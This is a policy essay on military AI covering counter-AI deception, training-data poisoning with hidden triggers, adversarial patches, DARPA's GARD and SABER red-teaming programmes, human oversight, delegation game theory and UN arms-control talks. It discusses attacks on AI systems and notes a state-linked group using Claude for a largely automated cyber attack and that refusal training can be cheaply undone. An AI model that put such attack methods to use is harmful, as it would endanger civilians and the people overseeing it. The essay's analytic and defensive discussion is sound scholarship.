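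PLA writers divide an opponent's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and *PLA Daily* argued in May 2025 that the surest way to defeat it is to attack all three at once. Troops attack the data by planting false information and disguising one vehicle as another, even copying its engine vibration. They attack the algorithms with inputs designed to exploit a model's weak spots or make it search fruitlessly. They attack computing power physically by striking data centres and links, or indirectly by filling the spectrum with so much noise that the enemy's computers waste capacity processing it. Chinese companies sell some of the equipment, including full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

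The PLA also expects opponents to do the same to its machines. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment began mixing real and fake targets in its drills. *PLA Daily* has warned commanders against depending on technology and recommends exercises in which they practise overruling software when it is wrong. An adversary that follows this advice would be harder to deceive than the careless one that advocates of counter-AI often assume.

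### American proposals

Singer and Graham want American units to face opponents equipped with AI reconnaissance and deception kits, and want every major exercise to include real and fake targets. Their proposal is mainly defensive.

In March 2025, in C4ISRNET, Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon, called for an offensive doctrine of "AI counter measures". His model is chaff, the strips of aluminium foil that British aircraft dropped in the Second World War to fill German radar screens with false echoes. He would similarly confuse Chinese language models by giving American weapons ambiguous names and flooding the internet with irrelevant material about them. He would also study how PLA programmers communicate to predict flaws in their software, exploit the biases of China's leaders, and attack the chips, power and cooling that AI depends on.

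De Caro supports these ideas with historical analogies rather than tests, and the ideas vary in quality. Data centres do need power and cooling. But junk on the internet would mostly affect software that uses data from the internet, not a drone that recognises tanks from the air. American models use the same data, so they would take in the same junk.

The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes the narrower proposal that American intelligence agencies poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI in peacetime, under US covert action law. Each operation would need a written presidential decision, called a finding, and notice to Congress. He thinks a recruited engineer inside the adversary's programme would have the greatest chance of success, though this is also the hardest and riskiest method.

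Conti says planners should not promise that poisoning will "ensure misidentification", only that it may make misidentification more likely. He sees mistrust as a second benefit, because an adversary that stops trusting its targeting software might return to slower human decisions. Poisoning would then narrow the oversight gap by pushing the adversary to supervise its weapons more closely. But it can't easily deliver both benefits at once, because poison that nobody suspects causes errors but no mistrust, and once the adversary suspects it, engineers will start cleaning the data.

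### What GARD and SABER tested

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run one programme to protect AI from deception and another to find out how well deception works in the field. The first was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA's *GARD* page, existing defences worked only against particular attacks, and the programme sought defences against broad categories of attack. One such attack is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes image-recognition software err. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, gave the example of a sticker that makes software mistake a tank for a school bus.

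GARD produced a testing platform, a toolbox of attacks and defences, and a set of photographs of real printed patches. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme was ending. GARD didn't find a permanent solution, and its manager, Bruce Draper, never expected one. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast *How to secure AI systems*, he called the contest between attackers and defenders a "game of cat and mouse" and doubted that any one defence could stay perfect.

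Later work with GARD's photographs shows what he meant. *PAD* (2024) presented a defence that finds and removes patches it hasn't seen before, and it cut the attacks' success rate on those photographs to 2.27%. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several defences on 540 frames of printed patches filmed with a phone. Two older or rival methods removed the patch effectively. PAD did worse than many others because it sometimes misidentified people as patches, which on a weapon could make the software miss a pedestrian.

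The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a team that attacks the Pentagon's own AI under realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page says the programme is needed because nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks "in operational settings", so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a two-year plan. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months attacking self-driving ground vehicles, which carry cameras and laser scanners, and then does the same with drones, which carry colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells the attackers to consider effects on more than one sensor.

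DARPA does not appear to have published any results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract only in February 2026, so the most relevant American evidence may be a year or more away.

### From the laboratory to the field

The best available test of whether laboratory attacks work outside the laboratory used ordinary cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published methods for hiding road signs from software. They did not know how the cars' software worked, just as a military usually would not know how an enemy weapon's software works. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with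 an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The other two combinations worked every time, so a military that happens on the right method for a particular target can succeed consistently.

One likely reason for the failures is that once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it. An attacker therefore has to hide the sign every time the car might detect it. If the car looks twenty times and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working each time, the sign stays hidden throughout only 12% of the time. Faking a sign is much easier, because the car has to detect it only once. With just a 10% chance per look, a fake sign succeeds 88% of the time over the same twenty looks.

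If weapons store targets in the same way, defenders should put more effort into displaying false targets than into hiding real ones. A designer could make fakes less effective by requiring the weapon to recognise a target in many observations before it fires. That delays firing, though by less than asking a person would.

Patches have other limits. In the phone tests, they became less effective in brighter light. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns in ordinary camouflage colours that would be less conspicuous to a human soldier than a typical patch. These patterns kept some of their effect on detection software but seemed to disrupt it less when they covered a person's clothes. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) add in the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that using sturdier models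 and combining data from several sensors can greatly increase the resources an attacker needs.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that attackers who can get access may find it more practical to break into the computers around the AI than to trick the model. That access would be hard to get on a Chinese military network, so a sensible force would spend first on decoys and jamming, which both sides use in Ukraine, and treat adversarial patches and data poisoning as experiments.

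### How quickly opponents adapt

An unsupervised drone that dives into a plywood decoy of a missile launcher destroys most of the evidence of its mistake. If jamming has cut the drone's link, the force that sent it may even count the decoy as a real launcher destroyed. A force that doesn't monitor its machines should therefore be slower to discover that they are failing, and that delay may be a more durable advantage for the defender than the machines' difficulty in recognizing decoys.

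Plywood decoys won't fool drones forever, because reconnaissance aircraft will eventually photograph the splinters. If the drones' owners update their software as often as Ukraine does, the drones could soon learn to recognise decoys from a good set of pictures. In 2024, Chinese researchers published a framework for underwater drones to detect and ignore acoustic decoys. But fixing one weakness does not fix the others, and a model that learns to reject plywood decoys may still accept inflatable ones. *Hacking AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that engineers often cannot patch a machine-learning model as they would ordinary software.

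The CIA project recommended saving some deceptions for when they would matter most. If a defender uses its best decoys to protect one supply truck, the enemy can learn from them. Keeping them hidden until an invasion may give the defender a few days of surprise, but it has to test them on its own drones because they haven't been tried against the enemy.

### Civilians and the law of deception

Weak oversight makes counter-AI measures more effective but also more dangerous, because a deceived weapon still explodes somewhere. If spoofing shifts a drone's estimated position 800 metres too far east, the drone may miss a barracks and hit whatever stands 800 metres to the west. A fake launcher beside a village draws missiles to the village. Human operators might notice the error and call off the attack, but the adversary in question has none.

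Defenders can reduce the danger by putting decoys in empty fields and by favoring measures that make a weapon lose its target over those that give it a new one. They can't always predict how a deceived or disrupted weapon will behave, but a drone that nobody interferes with may kill the people in the barracks, and perhaps civilians nearby.

The main treaty on deception is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by tricking him into believing that the law protects him or requires him to protect someone. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire commit perfidy. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the older bans on treacherous killing and on misusing the red cross emblem.

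A plywood launcher is plainly a ruse. Turek's tank that software mistakes for a school bus is harder to classify. If the crew uses the sticker only to escape attack, it probably isn't perfidy, because the deception doesn't get anyone killed or captured. If the disguised tank drives up to the enemy and fires, it looks much more like perfidy, though the rule is about betraying an adversary's confidence and a drone has none. Painting a red cross on the tank would be illegal whatever the crew did next. The school bus disguise also has a practical drawback, because an enemy who discovers it may reprogram its drones to stop sparing school buses.

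The protocol requires both sides to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. Defenders must also avoid placing military objectives near densely populated areas as far as feasible. A fake launcher in a schoolyard would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of those rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, so an army that knows decoys are widespread and still launches drones that nobody checks shares the blame with the deceiver for the resulting harm.

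Conti would use the wartime rules of distinction, proportionality and necessity as guides for a covert operation in peacetime, though he does not claim that they bind it. Planners would poison only military systems and design any hidden trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations. He accepts that if a corrupted system killed civilians anyway, the adversary might find the tampering and blame the United States.

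### Poison that spreads and access that alarms

Developers reuse data, so a poisoned set of vehicle pictures could end up in a civilian product. A model that learned to ignore certain trucks might then steer a delivery van. China makes such reuse more likely by deliberately mixing civilian and military AI development. An insider could confine the poison to a military archive, but couldn't control who copies the archive later. Conti also admits that the United States relies heavily on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived data, so it would suffer if poisoning became normal.

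Covert access creates a different risk, which is that the adversary may see it as preparation for an attack. Conti himself classes poisoning as "preparation of the environment", a special-operations term for secretly creating favourable conditions for a later operation. A Chinese official who discovers an American agent in a targeting laboratory cannot easily tell whether Washington wants insurance against a Chinese attack or is planning its own. Kunertova warns that the effects of cyber operations are hard to assess and attribute while they are happening, and that outsiders may struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary malfunction.

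Supporters could answer that cyber operations are not especially provocative. When Kunertova's workshop considered an AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region, participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare as first responses and placed cyber operations in a second group with conventional strikes. But they were considering a response to an attack already under way, which is much easier to justify than secret tampering in peacetime. Decoys and camouflage avoid this problem because a defender can prepare them on its own territory.

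### The same faults at home

American AI can make the same mistakes. The *White paper* (2026) on transferring civilian research to defence notes that validating a model only in normal conditions gives no evidence of how it will behave when an enemy interferes. A force that requires human approval has some protection, since a person may recognise a plywood decoy. It has less protection when operators are tired, see only what the software shows them, or face a decoy designed to fool people.

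Ordinary computer security would help a good deal in protecting AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first barrier against probably most attacks on AI. Work on attacking AI also overlaps with work on protecting it. A team that learns how to fool an American drone has found a fault to repair and a method to try on a Chinese drone.

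The overlap also helps opponents. Draper wanted the whole free world to have GARD's tools, so DARPA published them. Chinese and Russian engineers can download them and use them to harden the drones that American forces hope to deceive.

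## The case for restraint and agreements between rivals

Supporters of restraint think the safest preparation includes changing what the adversary does, whereas the other four answers take its unsupervised machines as given. They want rivals to delegate fewer decisions to machines, or at least to agree on how to behave when a machine does something nobody ordered. Each government would do this out of self-interest, because it too would suffer from an accidental war.

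### The delegation game

Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval or delegate to machines. The scores below are relative to the outcome in which both keep approval, which scores zero. A side that delegates alone gains 3 by being faster, and the slower side loses 6 because it may lose troops or ground it can't get back. If both delegate, neither is faster. Delegating also causes harm through friendly fire, civilian deaths and unintended clashes, which takes 1 from the score of each side that delegates in the first table. A's score comes first in each cell.

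| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| A delegates | 2, −6 | −1, −1 |

A does better by delegating whether B keeps approval (2 rather than 0) or delegates (−1 rather than −6). The same is true for B, so both delegate and end up with −1, although both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a side that is certain of its rival's restraint gains by delegating, so trust doesn't solve the problem.

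In the second table the machines' mistakes cost 4.

| | B keeps approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| A delegates | −1, −6 | −4, −4 |

Now A should keep approval if B keeps it, and delegate if B delegates. Each side would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. A has to believe there is at least a two-thirds chance that B will keep approval, because at exactly two-thirds both of A's choices average −2.

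If the harm from mistakes exceeds 6, A should keep requiring human approval whatever B does, because A's own machines would harm it more than a faster enemy would.

The numbers are invented, and critics of delegation would dispute that speed is worth as much as 3. But the comparison helps show where agreements have a chance. Two armies already at war are probably in the first game, because one more mistake changes little. Two navies shadowing each other in peacetime may be in the second, because a single shot could start a war.

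Repeating the first game can also make restraint worthwhile. A side that cheats gains 2 in the first round, but if its rival then delegates too, the cheater loses 1 in every later round. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater expects fewer than two later rounds. If the rival takes five rounds to notice, however, the cheater gains 10 and comes out ahead unless at least ten rounds of losses follow. Agreements therefore depend heavily on how quickly each side can see what the other is doing.

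### Rules for encounters

Some confidence-building measures leave both sides free to delegate and only try to prevent misunderstandings. The simplest is a hotline. If a drone strays across a border, its owner can call to say that it is lost and where it is heading. A hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

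Before a navy tests forty uncrewed boats, it could tell its rival where and when the test will happen and how the boats will react to a ship that comes close. The rival's captains could then stay away, and they would be less likely to mistake the test for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988, each promising at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. A state that gives notice loses some secrecy, and a state could abuse the practice by announcing fake tests across a strait that it wants others to avoid.

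In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a broader set of measures for military AI. States could mark autonomous vehicles so that others know no person is steering. They could declare some areas off limits to these vehicles, such as those where rival forces operate close together. They could also negotiate an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that Washington and Moscow signed in 1972.

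Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, captains may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. They use agreed signals to show their intentions, and the two navies meet every year to review incidents. A similar agreement for machines could set how close an uncrewed boat may come to a crewed ship, which signals it must recognise, and what happens to one that breaks down. In December 2016, a Chinese ship picked up an American underwater glider in the South China Sea while its mother ship was trying to recover it. China took five days to return the glider, a dispute that agreed rules might have settled within hours.

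Programmers can build such rules into a boat and test them, which is harder to do with a captain. But a rival can exploit predictable behaviour, as it can with preset limits on weapons. If a boat must always turn away from any vessel within 500 metres, a rival could drive it out of a strait with a few fishing boats.

These measures could also encourage delegation. If a hotline and an incidents agreement reduce the harm from mistakes from 4 to 2, the second game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Both sides then delegate and get −2, which is worse than the 0 they would get if both held back but better than the −4 they would get by delegating without the measures. Rivals who are going to delegate anyway should therefore still want these measures.

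### Answering for what machines do

A statement of responsibility instead raises the cost of mistakes for the side that delegates. A government would declare in advance that it answers for whatever its machines do and will not offer a malfunction as an excuse. If it then expects to pay compensation or face retaliation for each error, its cost might rise from 1 to 4, which would turn the first game into the second.

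Much of this is already law, since a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. In 2019 the countries in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that humans cannot transfer accountability to machines. A declaration would still help in a crisis, because a rival would know that an attack by a "faulty" drone would be treated like any other attack. The government that made the declaration would be committed to the same standard, though it might later want to blame a malfunction for an attack by its own drones.

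Governments can pay compensation for a mistake without admitting legal liability. The United States did so in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed aboard the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The payment came almost eight years after the attack, too late to ease the crisis.

Assigning responsibility for an AI agent's actions also achieves little if nobody can establish whose agent it was. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could make deterrence fail. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little to fear from rules on liability. This is a bigger problem for cyber agents, which often work through hijacked computers, than for a drone that leaves wreckage.

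### The 2024 nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment together in 2022.

The Lima statement is a political commitment that neither side can enforce. It includes no way to check compliance and sets no limit on how far AI may shape the warnings and advice that reach the person who decides. Biden left office two months later, and an American president can abandon such a statement without Congress's approval, but neither government appears to have withdrawn it. If the Senate's draft ban on letting AI decide on a nuclear launch becomes law, the American commitment will be harder to abandon.

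Rival governments could agree not to let software start a nuclear war probably because a mistake would be so destructive. A government has little reason to allow it, even if its rival does, so the promise required little sacrifice. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the same governments would restrain their drones, where delegating decisions to software might bring an advantage.

### The UN talks

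The main forum for a wider agreement is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members add rules for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through protocols. They have adopted five, the latest in 2003. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with two proposals before it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years.

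Most governments wanted negotiations of some kind. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for them (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

The United States says that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons, and it prefers voluntary guidelines to a treaty. A senior diplomat quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said the US position had hardened over the six months before September. Russia, India and Turkey support that position. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that Russia wants the talks to balance humanitarian concerns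 against states' defence interests.

On the first day of the conference, Russia objected to the agenda and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates met informally to get around its veto. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

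In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the text was weakened overnight. The original plan was to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By about two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. An hour and a half later, both were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

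A group of government experts will work on that text in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

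China's position is less clear. It was not among the five countries that voted no in October, nor among those the EU diplomats named. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, runs without human control from start to finish, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a ban covered only weapons that meet all of these conditions, a drone with a working stop button would remain legal, so China could support the ban and give up very little.

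NSPM-11 accuses competitors of having little regard for human oversight, yet in Geneva the United States worked alongside Russia to avoid binding rules on such oversight. The two positions are compatible if Washington expects rivals to sign a treaty and cheat. But avoiding binding rules also means American officials are not using the talks to find out whether China would accept limits.

Løvold thinks governments serious about protecting people from these weapons must now look outside the CCW. Governments did that for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might reduce their use elsewhere, but it would not bind the adversaries that American and European planners worry about most. Those adversaries' neighbours might also leave it, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided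 to leave the landmine treaty in 2025 because of the threat from Russia.

### Making restraint believable

A state that wants its rival to hold back has to convince it that it will hold back too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise credible. The paper considers AI so powerful that the United States could use it to threaten other countries' survival, and how to keep frightened rivals from starting a war to prevent that. Much of its reasoning also applies to delegated weapons, where the stakes are smaller.

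They sort signals by who bears the loss, what is lost, and when. A state ties its hands if breaking its promise would harm it later, for example by damaging its reputation. In the first game, a penalty of 3 for being the first to delegate would turn the gain of 2 into a loss of 1. Restraint would then be worthwhile for a side that was at least five-sixths sure its rival would also hold back. Patell and Guest warn that the penalty must exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by cheating, and they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary.

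A sacrifice is less convincing if the state loses the same amount whether or not it later keeps its word. A government might scrap a thousand autonomous drones in front of foreign observers. If it secretly planned to keep five thousand more, it would willingly accept that loss to be trusted, perhaps more willingly than an honest government would, because it has more to gain from the trust. A deposit that the state recovers only if it keeps its word would be a better signal. Patell and Guest discuss holding assets in escrow for this purpose, though they admit it has little precedent. Somebody would also have to judge whether the state had kept its word.

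The strongest signal is a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option to delegate altogether. For example, an army could build drones whose warheads cannot arm without a coded signal from an operator. An enemy could then keep the warheads from arming by jamming the signal, so the army would give up the ability to attack despite jamming, which is what makes delegation attractive.

Patell and Guest give two reasons a rival might doubt a promise that is sincere today. First, a big shift in power could make today's penalties for breaking it look trivial. This matters less for drones, which are unlikely to free any country from needing allies and trade. Second, governments change their minds. This matters a great deal for weapons policy, because NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to review its directive every year and a new president can replace the memorandum. A limit written into law by Congress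 would reassure a rival more.

Diplomatic assurances are easy to give, so on their own they prove little. Patell and Guest still value regular talks, because repeated assurances give some evidence that intentions have not changed and talks let a government learn whether its rival believes them. They also point out that partial reassurance can be enough. In their case, it only has to keep the rival from reaching the point at which it would start a war. In the second delegation game, it only has to raise the rival's confidence above two-thirds.

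### What rivals can check

Software limits are very hard to verify. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need to know that the American AI systems it is aware of lack the dangerous abilities or would refuse to use them, and that no secret systems exist. Even a model that passed inspection might not stay safe, because anyone with a copy of its internal parameters can often cheaply undo its training to refuse requests.

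An inspector could watch a drone wait for human approval in a demonstration, but its crew might be able to remove that requirement by changing a setting. Reading the drone's code would tell her more, but it would also help her country's engineers design decoys for it, so its owner would probably refuse. She also could not know what drones were kept elsewhere.

Rivals did cooperate on nuclear arms control, as Generous and colleagues note, but the treaties mostly limited things that satellites and inspectors could count, such as missiles and launchers. Agreements on autonomous weapons would be easier to check if they also limited things that rivals can observe. Radar can show that an uncrewed boat has crossed a line, but not whether a person was steering it. An area off limits to all uncrewed boats is therefore much easier to police than one off limits only to autonomous boats. Rivals can also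 observe whether a test took place at the announced location, how close a drone came to a ship, and whether anyone answered the hotline.

To help establish what happened after an incident, each side could give the other a daily digital fingerprint of its machines' logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The logs themselves would stay secret. If a drone then fired on a ship, its owner could release that day's log, and the rival could recompute the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. This would make it hard to invent a human operator or a malfunction after the event, though it would not prove that the original log was complete or accurate.

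### If the other side cheats

A rival can exploit nearly all of these measures. It could hide missile launchers in an area where the other side has promised not to send drones. It could use the hotline to blame a deliberate probe on a software fault. It could also keep negotiating in Geneva until 2028 while building whatever it wants.

A state can limit the damage from cheating by choosing promises it can end quickly. An agreement to keep weapons out of an area could lapse as soon as either side finds them there. A ban on a whole class of weapons is riskier, since a country that has stopped making them may need years to catch up. The United States could also test software that delegates decisions to AI agents and hold it in reserve, switched off. That would protect it against cheating, but a Chinese planner would see drones that could change their behaviour overnight and might prepare for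 the worst.

Other measures are worth having even if the rival does nothing in return. A military that can recall its drones can stop its own mistakes. One that investigates near misses will have fewer accidents, whether or not it shares the findings. Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches protects a country from faults in its own software, and a staffed hotline costs very little.

Defences also make restraint safer. In the second game, a side that keeps human approval while its rival delegates loses 6. If automatic guns and decoys cut that loss to 4.5, the side needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will also keep approval, down from two-thirds. If they cut the loss below 4, it should keep approval whatever the rival does.

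## Do China and Russia really supervise their AI less?

The evidence that China and Russia supervise their AI less is mixed, and the United States and Ukraine are also giving their machines more autonomy. The question matters because, in the second delegation game, each side should keep human approval only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. American policy assumes that rivals won't. NSPM-11 describes them as having little regard for human oversight, and most of the debate starts from a similar assumption.

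Four kinds of evidence help answer this question: what a government tells other governments (declared policy), what its officers teach each other about how to fight (doctrine), what its forces could delegate to machines (fielded systems), and what they have delegated (observed use). These can conflict. For example, an army might promise the UN that people will stay in control, teach its officers that they need only watch, buy a drone that can operate in either mode, and then leave the automatic mode off because nobody trusts it.

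Most armies keep their rules of engagement secret, so a lack of published rules does not show a lack of control. China has joined Additional Protocol I, which obliges it to review whether new weapons are lawful. Gerald Mako notes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that outsiders can see very little of those reviews, but that other major powers are also secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building.

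### What China tells the UN

China's proposed ban covers only weapons that combine all five traits described earlier, so it would outlaw very little. But China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) also describes the weapons China would allow. These may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

Taken literally, that standard is stricter than the American one. Directive 3000.09 allows a force to launch a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it is designed to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. The second brigade's drones would stop being acceptable under China's standard as soon as jamming cut their links, because nobody could suspend them. But the ban would not cover them, since they attack only certain vehicles and do not learn in the field. China does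 not explain what should happen to weapons that fit neither category.

The standard is also not binding. China wants each country to choose its own measures. Its *Working paper* (2025) for a later UN meeting adds general principles but no new limits on autonomy. Mako thinks China's position is closer in practice to keeping a human on the loop than to requiring approval of each attack.

Chinese diplomats don't see their definition as a loophole. In interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Chinese delegates to the UN talks thought weapons with zero human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries like the United States. NSPM-11 makes the same assumption about America's competitors. A diplomat who expected such American weapons could see even a narrow ban as a useful limit on the United States.

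### What Chinese officers write

The best recent evidence on doctrine comes from *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party commands the PLA. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles. The number of articles that explicitly reserved the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

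Much of this increase came from the newspaper publishing more about AI. The number of articles that mentioned AI or uncrewed systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, while the share of them that reserved authority to a commander rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. Still, the newspaper has not dropped the principle as its coverage of AI has grown more enthusiastic. Officials approve everything it prints, so Lim treats the articles as evidence of the PLA's institutional commitment and not of what individual officers believe. A keyword count also cannot show how any unit sets up its weapons.

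Final authority can also mean several things. According to one *PLA Daily* article, summarised in *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), having a human in the loop is an intermediate stage, and armies will move to a human on the loop. Another, reported in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), asserted that even autonomous missile defences typically leave final decisions to human operators. If that is true of Chinese air defences, their crews keep more control than an American crew running Patriot in automatic mode.

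*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a 2021 study by the American defence research organisation CNA, found a similar range of opinion in 52 Chinese articles. Most of the Chinese writers wanted people to stay dominant, and they broadly agreed that people should decide when to start and stop fighting. They disagreed about tactics. Two writers would have people assign the mission and then let weapons scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves. Another thought total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". A few expected AI to take people out of the loop altogether. Americans disagree about as widely. Kendall warns that a human in the loop will lose, while campaigners want human control over each attack.

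Chinese experts also have practical reasons to distrust the technology. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. The experts worried that commanders would not understand an AI system's recommendations, that it could not tell combatants from civilians, and that losing control of it could escalate a war. They pointed out that China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it lacks combat data to train its weapons on, and some military records are still on paper.

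Bresnick selected these 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are. PLA authors wrote only 20 of them, and all 59 predate today's AI agents. The writers generally wanted China to build AI weapons anyway, because they saw a chance to catch up with the United States. But they clearly thought control mattered, and they expected untrustworthy AI to be ineffective in combat as well as dangerous.

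### A leader who distrusts his officers

Hill and Gerras expect authoritarian rulers to delegate to machines partly because they fear their own generals. That fear could just as easily lead to tighter control. Wirth (2025), in *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘world-class Military’*, argues that Xi Jinping's centralisation of decisions conflicts with the mission command that Chinese doctrine prescribes. A leader who restricts his officers' initiative may also restrict the autonomy of drones.

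On the other hand, a leader may find software more obedient than his officers. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to companies in 2023 and 2024. Many were for software to help commanders make decisions, which the PLA sees partly as a way to compensate for weak officers. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests show what the PLA wanted to buy, not whether it received anything that worked, and none was for a major weapon.

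Lim doubts that software can replace the officers Xi has removed. The investigations announced in January 2026 left the Central Military Commission with only Xi and a disciplinary official who has never commanded troops in the field. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and planning software that draws on their reports will repeat the exaggeration.

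China could therefore combine strict political control with poor oversight, which is a different problem from the one NSPM-11 describes. A small staff in Beijing might approve every major attack, but on the basis of false reports that no experienced officer had questioned.

### Chinese systems in use

Outsiders know much less about what Chinese weapons actually do, because China has not fought a recent war and so has no combat record to compare with the advertising. Defense One (2025) describes a "synthetic brigade" that China put on display, which combined armoured vehicles, drone swarms, loitering munitions and electronic warfare, but a display shows what the makers want people to believe. Brookings (2020) warned that it is hard to tell how sophisticated China's "autonomous" weapons are and that their level of autonomy may vary, which still seems right.

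The cyber evidence is more direct. In September 2025 attackers used Claude for the largely automated operation described earlier, which Anthropic attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, call an attack that month the first documented autonomous cyber attack. If Anthropic's attribution is right, at least one Chinese state-sponsored group is willing to let an agent do most of the work in an attack. But military units, including those that operate missiles, may follow very different rules.

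### Russia: jamming or doctrine?

At the UN talks, Russia has accepted that people should keep control of autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how. Its obstruction of November's conference shows that it doesn't want binding rules, but is little evidence of how Russian units supervise their drones. The United States also opposes binding rules, and its officials would not accept that opposition as evidence of weak American oversight.

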